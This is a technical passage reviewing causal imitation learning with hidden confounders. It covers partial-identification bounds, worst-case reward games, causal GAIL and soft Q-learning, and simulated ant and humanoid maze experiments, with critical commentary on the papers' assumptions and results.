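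Even under this assumption, independences usually determine only a class of diagrams. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that if there may be hidden variables, the class contains infinitely many diagrams. It avoids checking them individually by working with graphs that each summarise many diagrams. However, it studies bandits, problems in which the learner can try actions and observe the reward.

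For bandits, learning part of the diagram can be enough. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) gives conditions under which two diagrams that differ only in their two-headed arrows have the same set of interventions worth trying. Similarly, the first three diagrams in the table above lead to the same policy, so an imitator need not know which of them is correct.

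No published result seems to give a complete test of imitability for a class of diagrams, but there is a simple sufficient condition. If one set of covariates is admissible in every diagram of the class, cloning from that set matches the expert whichever diagram is correct. It isn't enough for each diagram to have some admissible set. On the icy highway without roadworks, the two drivers leave the same records but earn 0.75 and 0.67. Any given policy earns the same on both drivers' roads, so no policy can match them both.

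Bareinboim and colleagues take the diagram as given when they discuss imitation, and they list learning it ("model induction") as a separate task. De Haan and colleagues' method doesn't need a known diagram because the imitator can query the expert or try out policies. They validated it only in synthetic settings, which were simpler than the realistic ones where they had observed the problem.

### Bounds for Markov decision processes

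Another response to limited knowledge is to calculate how bad a policy could be. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this without a detailed diagram of the task, assuming only that it is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action. The state, the action and fresh noise determine the reward and the next state. The expert also sees the noise, but the imitator sees only the state.

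The hidden noise prevents the developer from calculating exactly what an action would achieve, but the records still put bounds on it. Suppose the driver brakes in 20 per cent of cases in some state, and the reward in those cases averages 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always brakes would do the same as the driver in those 20 per cent, which contribute 0.18 to the average. In the other 80 per cent, the reward for braking could be anything from 0 to 1. The average reward for always braking in this state is therefore between 0.18 and 0.98.

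In general, let r(s,x) be the expert's average reward when it chooses action x in state s, and let R(s,x) be the average reward if a policy always chooses x there. Then

r(s,x) · P(x|s) ≤ R(s,x) ≤ r(s,x) · P(x|s) + 1 − P(x|s).

The same kind of bound applies to the probability of moving to a particular next state. Calculating such bounds on an effect that the records do not determine is called partial identification. The records usually lack the reward, so the developer has to supply a family of candidate functions for r.

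What the method can guarantee depends on what the hidden noise affects besides the expert's action.

| The hidden noise also affects | Result |
|---|---|
| neither the reward nor the next state | ordinary imitation methods apply |
| only the reward | a guarantee if the worst-case calculation succeeds |
| only the next state | a guarantee if the worst-case calculation succeeds |
| both | no guarantee |

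In the last case, knowing the observed probabilities does not make imitation possible. Ruan and colleagues prove that for any records in which every combination of values has a positive probability, there is a compatible model in which every policy earns less than the expert from every state. With a single decision, the proof sets each action's reward to its lower bound. The expert's average reward in a state is the sum of r(s,x) · P(x|s) over all actions, while a policy earns only a weighted average of these terms. If there are two equally common actions and the expert always earns 1, each term is 0.5, so every policy earns 0.5, as in the exclusive-or model.

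The paper illustrates the theorem with 1,000 random decision processes, in which the imitators always did worse than the expert. This is weak evidence about typical tasks, because the comparison appears to use worst-case models. For one process, the paper lists all the probabilities and reports that its method falls 1.90 short of the expert. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the expert earns about 4.06 and the best policy in the worst compatible model earns about 2.16, also a difference of 1.90.

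If the hidden noise affects only the action and the reward, the developer knows how each policy moves between states. The imitator may then compensate for its uncertain rewards by reaching good states more often than the expert did. Suppose the driver earns a reward only at a safe distance from the car in front, and the average reward at this distance is the same for both actions. The driver is at a safe distance 60 per cent of the time and, when there, keeps a steady speed 90 per cent of the time. An imitator that always keeps a steady speed there is certain to earn at least 90 per cent of the driver's average reward at that distance. It therefore does at least as well overall if it is at a safe distance at least two thirds of the time.

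In the general case, Ruan and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest shortfall from the expert in the worst case across the candidate rewards. If that shortfall is zero or less, the policy is certain to do at least as well as the expert. This meets the looser standard of imitation, which doesn't require matching the reward distribution exactly.

If the candidate rewards include a positive one that is constant across all states and actions, the imitator gains nothing by visiting different states. Its guaranteed reward is then always below the expert's, provided the expert sometimes takes each action in every state. To meet the condition, the developer therefore has to know enough about the reward to rule this out, although the usual reason for imitation is that nobody can specify the reward.

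If the noise affects only the next state, the method evaluates each policy under the least favourable transitions that the records allow. For example, if two possible next states are worth 0.8 and 0.2, it gives the better one the lowest probability consistent with the records. The developer again has a guarantee only if the calculated shortfall is zero or less.

In simulations, the two methods did better than behavioural cloning and a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. One simulated driving, with slippery roads as a possible hidden factor. The other used intensive-care records, where hidden factors might include a patient's socioeconomic status. Neither example fits the assumption of fresh noise very well, since a slippery road usually stays slippery from one moment to the next and a patient's status hardly changes during a hospital stay. If a hidden factor persists, earlier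 states and actions contain information about it. This violates the requirement of a Markov decision process that, given the current state, the future does not depend on the past.

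## Learning a policy from the chosen covariates

The graphical tests determine which variables a policy should use, but not how to train it. If there are only a few binary covariates, a developer can count how often the expert chose each action in each recorded situation and copy those frequencies. But a walking robot receives dozens of sensor readings at every step and almost never gets the same combination twice, so its policy has to generalise from similar situations. Training methods differ in what information about the reward they require and in whether the imitator has to practise in the environment first.

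### Cloning and errors that accumulate

Causal behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning in which the model predicts each action Xi only from its covariates Zi. The imitator does not have to act during training, so the method suits tasks where experiments would be dangerous.

The guarantee for sequences assumes that the model reproduces P(xi|zi) exactly, but small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose a clone has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of making a mistake it cannot recover from. It gets through 300 steps 74 per cent of the time, 700 steps 50 per cent of the time and 2,000 steps 14 per cent of the time. The records rarely show how to recover, because the expert seldom gets into such trouble.

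Tagor and colleagues observed this decline in their simulated mazes, even though the clones used only the covariates that the causal analysis recommended. In a medium-sized maze, which takes the ant robot about 300 steps, the clone succeeded 89 per cent as often as the expert. In a large maze of about 700 steps, the figure was 71 per cent. The clone followed the expert's route at first, then drifted into places that the demonstrations did not cover. A simulated humanoid, which needed about 1,000 steps or more, succeeded only 31 per cent as often as the expert.

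These clones also output only one action for each input, but an exact match may require reproducing the expert's whole distribution of actions.

### A contest with a worst-case reward

A policy learned by behavioral cloning can at best match the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better if the developer knows something about the reward, such as which outcomes are preferable. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to cases with unobserved confounders, and Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar account.

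Both treat imitation as a game. The imitator picks a policy π, and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function R, from a family that the developer considers possible, that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

ν* = min_π max_R { E[R(Y)] − E[R(Y)|do(π)] }.

The first term is the expert's average reward and the second is the imitator's. If ν* is zero or less, the solution does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the family.

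Recall the driver who sets the distance Y = X and picks X = 1 nine times out of ten, with the reward αY. Suppose the developer knows that α is positive, but not how large it is. A policy that picks X = 1 with probability q has a gap of

0.9α − qα = α(0.9 − q).

For every positive α, the gap is smallest when q = 1, where it equals −0.1α. The imitator should therefore always pick 1, which earns α instead of the driver's 0.9α. If the imitator didn't know the sign of α, the opponent could choose a negative α and make the gap at q = 1 positive, so the only safe choice would be the clone, q = 0.9.

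The gain can be larger if the expert is poor. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, the reward is 1 when the action X differs from a recorded bit Z, but the expert picks X at random and earns 0.5 on average. The developer knows only that the average reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, where 0 < α < γ. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the average reward by α when z = 0 and lowers it by γ − α when z = 1. The policy X = not-Z is therefore best for every reward of this form, and it earns 1 in this example.

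Neither example has a confounder, so the developer can estimate the effect of an action from the cases in which the expert took it. But in the earlier model with X = not-U and Y = X ⊕ U, this estimate makes every policy look as good as the expert. The estimated gap is α − α = 0, although every policy earns 0.5α.

### Why the covariate sets have to be minimal

To play the game correctly, the developer has to calculate what each policy would achieve, not just what the clone would. Any admissible set is enough for this when there is a single action, but for a sequence of actions, some sets that allow successful cloning do not determine the effects of other policies.

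A small model shows the problem. Let U1, U2 and U3 be independent fair bits, let the expert choose X1 by a coin flip, and let

Z1 = U1 ⊕ U3

Z2 = U1 ⊕ U2

X2 = U2

Y = X1 ⊕ U3.

The diagram also has arrows from Z2 to X2, from Z2 to Y, and from X2 to Y, although these functions do not use them. The sequential test passes with {Z1} for X1 and {Z2} for X2, and the clone earns 0.5, the same as the expert.

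Suppose a developer evaluates the policy X1 = Z1, X2 = not-Z2 using the recorded cases where the expert's actions followed this pattern. In all the records, Z1 ⊕ Z2 ⊕ X2 equals U3, so in these cases U3 is not-Z1 and the reward is always 1. The policy looks perfect, but it earns only 0.5 because the imitator's X2 is unrelated to U2. Since the policy reacts to both Z1 and Z2, the developer compared cases that shared the same value of Z1 and the same value of Z2, which opened the path X2 ↔ Z2 ↔ Z1 ↔ Y.

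The imitator does not need Z1, because X1 has no backdoor path to the reward. Ruan and colleagues call a combination of covariates minimal if the test would fail after removing any variable from it. Here, the minimal combination is no covariates for X1 and {Z2} for X2. They prove that with a minimal combination the effect of every policy that uses those covariates follows from the joint distribution of the recorded variables and the reward. If every action can affect the reward, the formula is

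P(y|do(π)) = Σ P(y|x1, …, xn, z1, …, zn) · Π P(zi|earlier actions and covariates) · πi(xi|zi).

The sum is over all values of the actions and covariates, and the product is over the actions. In the small model, the formula correctly gives every policy that ignores Z1 an average reward of 0.5.

The formula conditions on the whole history at each step, whereas the sequential test only considers the covariates of the current action. The additional variables could open a path at a collider. But if the sets are minimal, arrows lead from each covariate to the reward, since a variable without such arrows is never needed to block a path. If an earlier covariate opened a path at a collider, following the arrows from that collider to the reward would give a backdoor path that was already open before the additional variables were included. This contradicts the assumption that the test passes. The argument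 does not apply to the small model, where no arrows lead from Z1 to the reward.

In the monograph by Bareinboim and colleagues, the records contain Y and only the function that scores it is unknown. In the version by Ruan and colleagues, the records lack Y itself, so the developer cannot estimate its average for given actions and covariates, r(x,z). This unknown factor appears in both the expert's and the imitator's reward, so the gap becomes

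Σ r(x,z) · (ρ(x,z) − ρπ(x,z)).

Here ρ(x,z) is how often each combination of actions and covariates occurs while the expert acts, and ρπ(x,z) is how often it would occur under the policy. The developer can calculate both from the records. The opponent chooses r.

### Solving the game

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, the multiplicative weights method solves the game in rounds. Each round finds the best policy for the current weights and then increases the weights of the features on which this policy falls furthest behind the expert. The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random.

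For more general rewards, Ruan and colleagues adapt generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a network D, the discriminator, to tell the expert's combinations of actions and covariates from the imitator's, while it trains the policy to make them indistinguishable:

min_π max_D { E[log D(x,z)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x,z))] }.

In the causal version, both the policy and the discriminator receive only the minimal covariates. Restricting the discriminator also matters because, on the icy highway, a discriminator with access to the braking of the car on the left would favour the clone that uses it. That clone fits the records better but earns a lower reward than the driver.

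Ruan and colleagues tested causal GAIL on a two-action task and on a highway task that combined real traffic data with a constructed reward.

| | Expert | Cloning from everything available | GAIL from everything available | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL with a hint about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Highway | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

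Without the hint, causal GAIL earned 0.49 on the highway, the same as causal cloning, so the hint accounts for the whole improvement over the expert.

(It is not clear what the hint was. Ruan and colleagues describe it as the knowledge that the average reward is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as a variable increases, and say that they encouraged higher values of the actions. But under the printed formulas, the average reward in the two-action task is 0.8 if the actions differ and 0.2 if they agree, and on the highway it is lower at higher speeds. The scores of 0.80 and 0.62 are the highest possible for policies with these covariates, so the method found the best policies, but the description does not explain how.)

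The game also works without an admissible set if the developer can calculate the effects of policies another way. The developer then has to check that the value of the game is zero or less, because the diagram no longer guarantees it. In a simulation where the front-door criterion applied, the expert earned 0.60, the clone 0.52 and the causal method 0.63.

### A sliding window for long tasks

The sequential test is hard to apply to tasks with thousands of steps. Tagor and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to compute the covariates for a one-step task and more than four hours for 2,000 steps. Four hours may be acceptable for a calculation done only once, but the resulting covariates are hard to use. The humanoid has 89 sensor readings per step, so by the end of a 2,000-step task its policy might need almost 178,000 inputs.

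Tagor and colleagues therefore run the test on a short version of the task. They choose a window of k steps, draw the diagram for k + 1 steps and apply FindOx to it. If the test passes, they note how many steps back each covariate lies and use the same pattern throughout the full task, dropping anything more than k steps old. They used a window of ten steps for the ant and two for the humanoid.

They prove that the resulting covariates satisfy the sequential criterion for the full task under two assumptions:

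- The influences on each step reach back at most k steps. This applies to the direct causes of a variable, the other members of its confounded component and the direct causes of those members.
- The same functions operate at every step, so the diagram repeats the same pattern.

The first assumption prevents open paths from reaching back beyond the window, and the second gives every window the same structure as the short diagram. The real reward may come hundreds of steps later, but every path to it from the current window must pass through the next k steps, which are connected to the window in the same way as the reward in the short diagram.

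It isn't enough for each arrow to be short. In an example from Tagor and colleagues, every arrow spans a single step, and hidden causes connect each observation O and each action X with its counterpart in the next step. If H is the last step, a one-step window leaves open the path

X_H ↔ X_{H−1} ← X_{H−2} → O_{H−1} ↔ O_H ↔ Y.

The policy conditions on all three colliders, while the one variable that could block the path, X_{H−2}, lies outside the window. Tagor and colleagues say that a two-step window solves the problem. It does block this path, but it leaves a longer one open:

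X_H ↔ X_{H−1} ↔ X_{H−2} ← X_{H−3} → O_{H−2} ↔ O_{H−1} ↔ O_H ↔ Y.

If hidden causes connect each step of a long task with the next, they link all the observations into one confounded component. Every fixed window then has the same weakness, and the first assumption fails.

Tagor and colleagues argue that simulated physics satisfies both assumptions because the next state depends only on the current one. That is true of the full state, but the imitator cannot observe the ant's orientation. The orientation at each step affects the next, and the expert responds to it at every step. Latent projection therefore puts all the expert's actions in a single confounded component. The theorem does not cover this case, so the window is only a plausible approximation in the mazes.

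### Learning to return to the expert's path

To deal with accumulating errors, Tagor and colleagues adapt two methods that learn a function Q(z,x), which estimates the total future reward after taking action x in situation z. Both methods are "soft" because they add a small bonus for keeping the actions varied. The causal versions change only the input, replacing the full sensor readings with the recommended covariates from the window.

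Soft Q imitation learning, or SQIL, gives every recorded step by the expert a reward of 1 and every step by the imitator a reward of 0. It then moves Q(z,x) towards

r + γ · (estimated value of the next situation),

where r is this artificial reward and γ is 0.99. Situations on the expert's route acquire high values, and the updates pass these values back to situations from which the imitator can reach the route. An imitator that has drifted off can therefore learn to return, even though the expert never demonstrated how.

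Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) uses the rewards implied by Q instead of assigning rewards in advance. The implied reward for each step is Q(z,x) minus γ times the value of the next situation. Training makes this reward high on the expert's steps and penalises large values on all steps, so that Q cannot grow without limit.

Both methods need to interact with the environment, for up to two million steps in these experiments, and so does GAIL. Only cloning learned from the records alone. To use the other methods on a driving task where a bad policy causes accidents, the developer would need a good simulator that includes the hidden influences that make the task difficult.

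### The maze experiments

Tagor and colleagues compared two versions of cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. The causal version of each uses the recommended covariates, and the other uses everything the imitator observes. The ant mazes have the hidden wind and the unreliable compass described earlier. In the humanoid mazes, hidden tremors disturb a vibration sensor, and only the expert observes the velocity of the robot's centre of mass. The causal versions ignore the compass and the vibration sensor. The experts were trained policies, not people. The table gives success rates after a change in the wind or the tremors.

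| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Cloning | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| GAIL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
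| SQIL | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| IQ-Learn | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |

In the ant mazes, every causal version did better than its counterpart, and the two soft Q-learning methods generally handled longer tasks best. GAIL did badly in the large maze because the robot has to reach the later sections before it can learn about them. When Tagor and colleagues used only the current readings, success rates fell for most methods, so the recent past evidently contains useful information.

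Causal IQ-Learn's lead over the expert in the large ant maze, 58.9 to 55.9 per cent, could easily be chance. Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, which accounts for the number of test runs but not for variation between training runs, and there were only three of those. The large humanoid maze is little use for judging any method, because the expert itself fails 93 per cent of the time and, with only 100 test runs per imitator, success rates of 8 and 5 per cent are indistinguishable.

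How much harm the compass did depended on how strongly the wind disturbed it. The table shows results for the medium ant maze.

| Strength of the disturbance | 15% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.7% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GAIL | 80.5% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 0% |
| SQIL | 80.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IQ-Learn | 80.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Range of the four causal versions | 77–87% | 81–88% | 80–85% | 74–91% |

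At the lowest disturbance strength, GAIL with the compass did slightly better than causal GAIL, which scored 76.6 per cent. A mostly accurate compass partly replaces the orientation that the imitator cannot observe, so ignoring it discards useful information. In the large maze, however, even the weak disturbance was harmful, and the best method with the compass reached 21 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for causal SQIL.

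### When the hidden conditions change

The imitability guarantee does not cover the ant results because the wind changed after training and the imitator cannot observe its orientation. The compass did little harm before the wind changed.

Tagor and colleagues use a simpler model to explain why ignoring the compass helps. A traveller can take an exposed route, which succeeds only if there is no wind, or a sheltered route, which succeeds three times out of four in any weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it faces, which is the sheltered one two times out of three. The imitator cannot observe which way it faces, and the wind reverses its compass. In the new conditions, the wind blows three quarters of the time.

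| | Original wind | New wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always following the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Always taking the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The clone without the compass matches the expert in both winds. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers every model that fits the diagram, including the one with the new wind, so in that model a policy that copies the new probabilities P(x|z) matches the expert. The old clone still does this, because the wind does not affect which way the expert faces and so leaves these probabilities as they were in the records.

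Other changes can break the match. If the expert now faces the sheltered route only one time in three and the wind never blows, the expert earns 0.92, but the clone still takes the sheltered route two times in three and earns only 0.83. In the ant maze, the wind pushes the robot itself, so it may well change how the expert's actions relate to the recorded positions and speeds. An admissible set would not guarantee a match there.

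Matching the expert also does not guarantee good performance. In the new wind, the expert keeps its old policy and its success rate falls to 58.3 per cent, while always taking the sheltered route would succeed 75 per cent of the time. An imitator cannot learn that the sheltered route is better from demonstrations in the old wind if they do not record success.

Standard methods for making imitation robust do not solve the compass problem. Many of them give more weight to situations that may become more common later, but they still predict what the expert did in each situation. Tagor and colleagues prove that, in the route example, every such method that chooses a single action per situation follows the compass, whatever weights it uses. But choosing better covariates does not stop a clone from drifting off course, so a long task may require both kinds of correction.

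The maze results are good evidence that a causal diagram can help a developer identify sensors that will mislead a policy when conditions change. They are weaker evidence about confounding in general, because Tagor and colleagues designed the disturbances and tested only sensors they knew to be unreliable. An engineer who knew that wind disturbs the compass might have left it out without any theory. A direct test of the imitability guarantee at this scale would compare expert and imitator in the original wind, on a long task where the covariates really are admissible.
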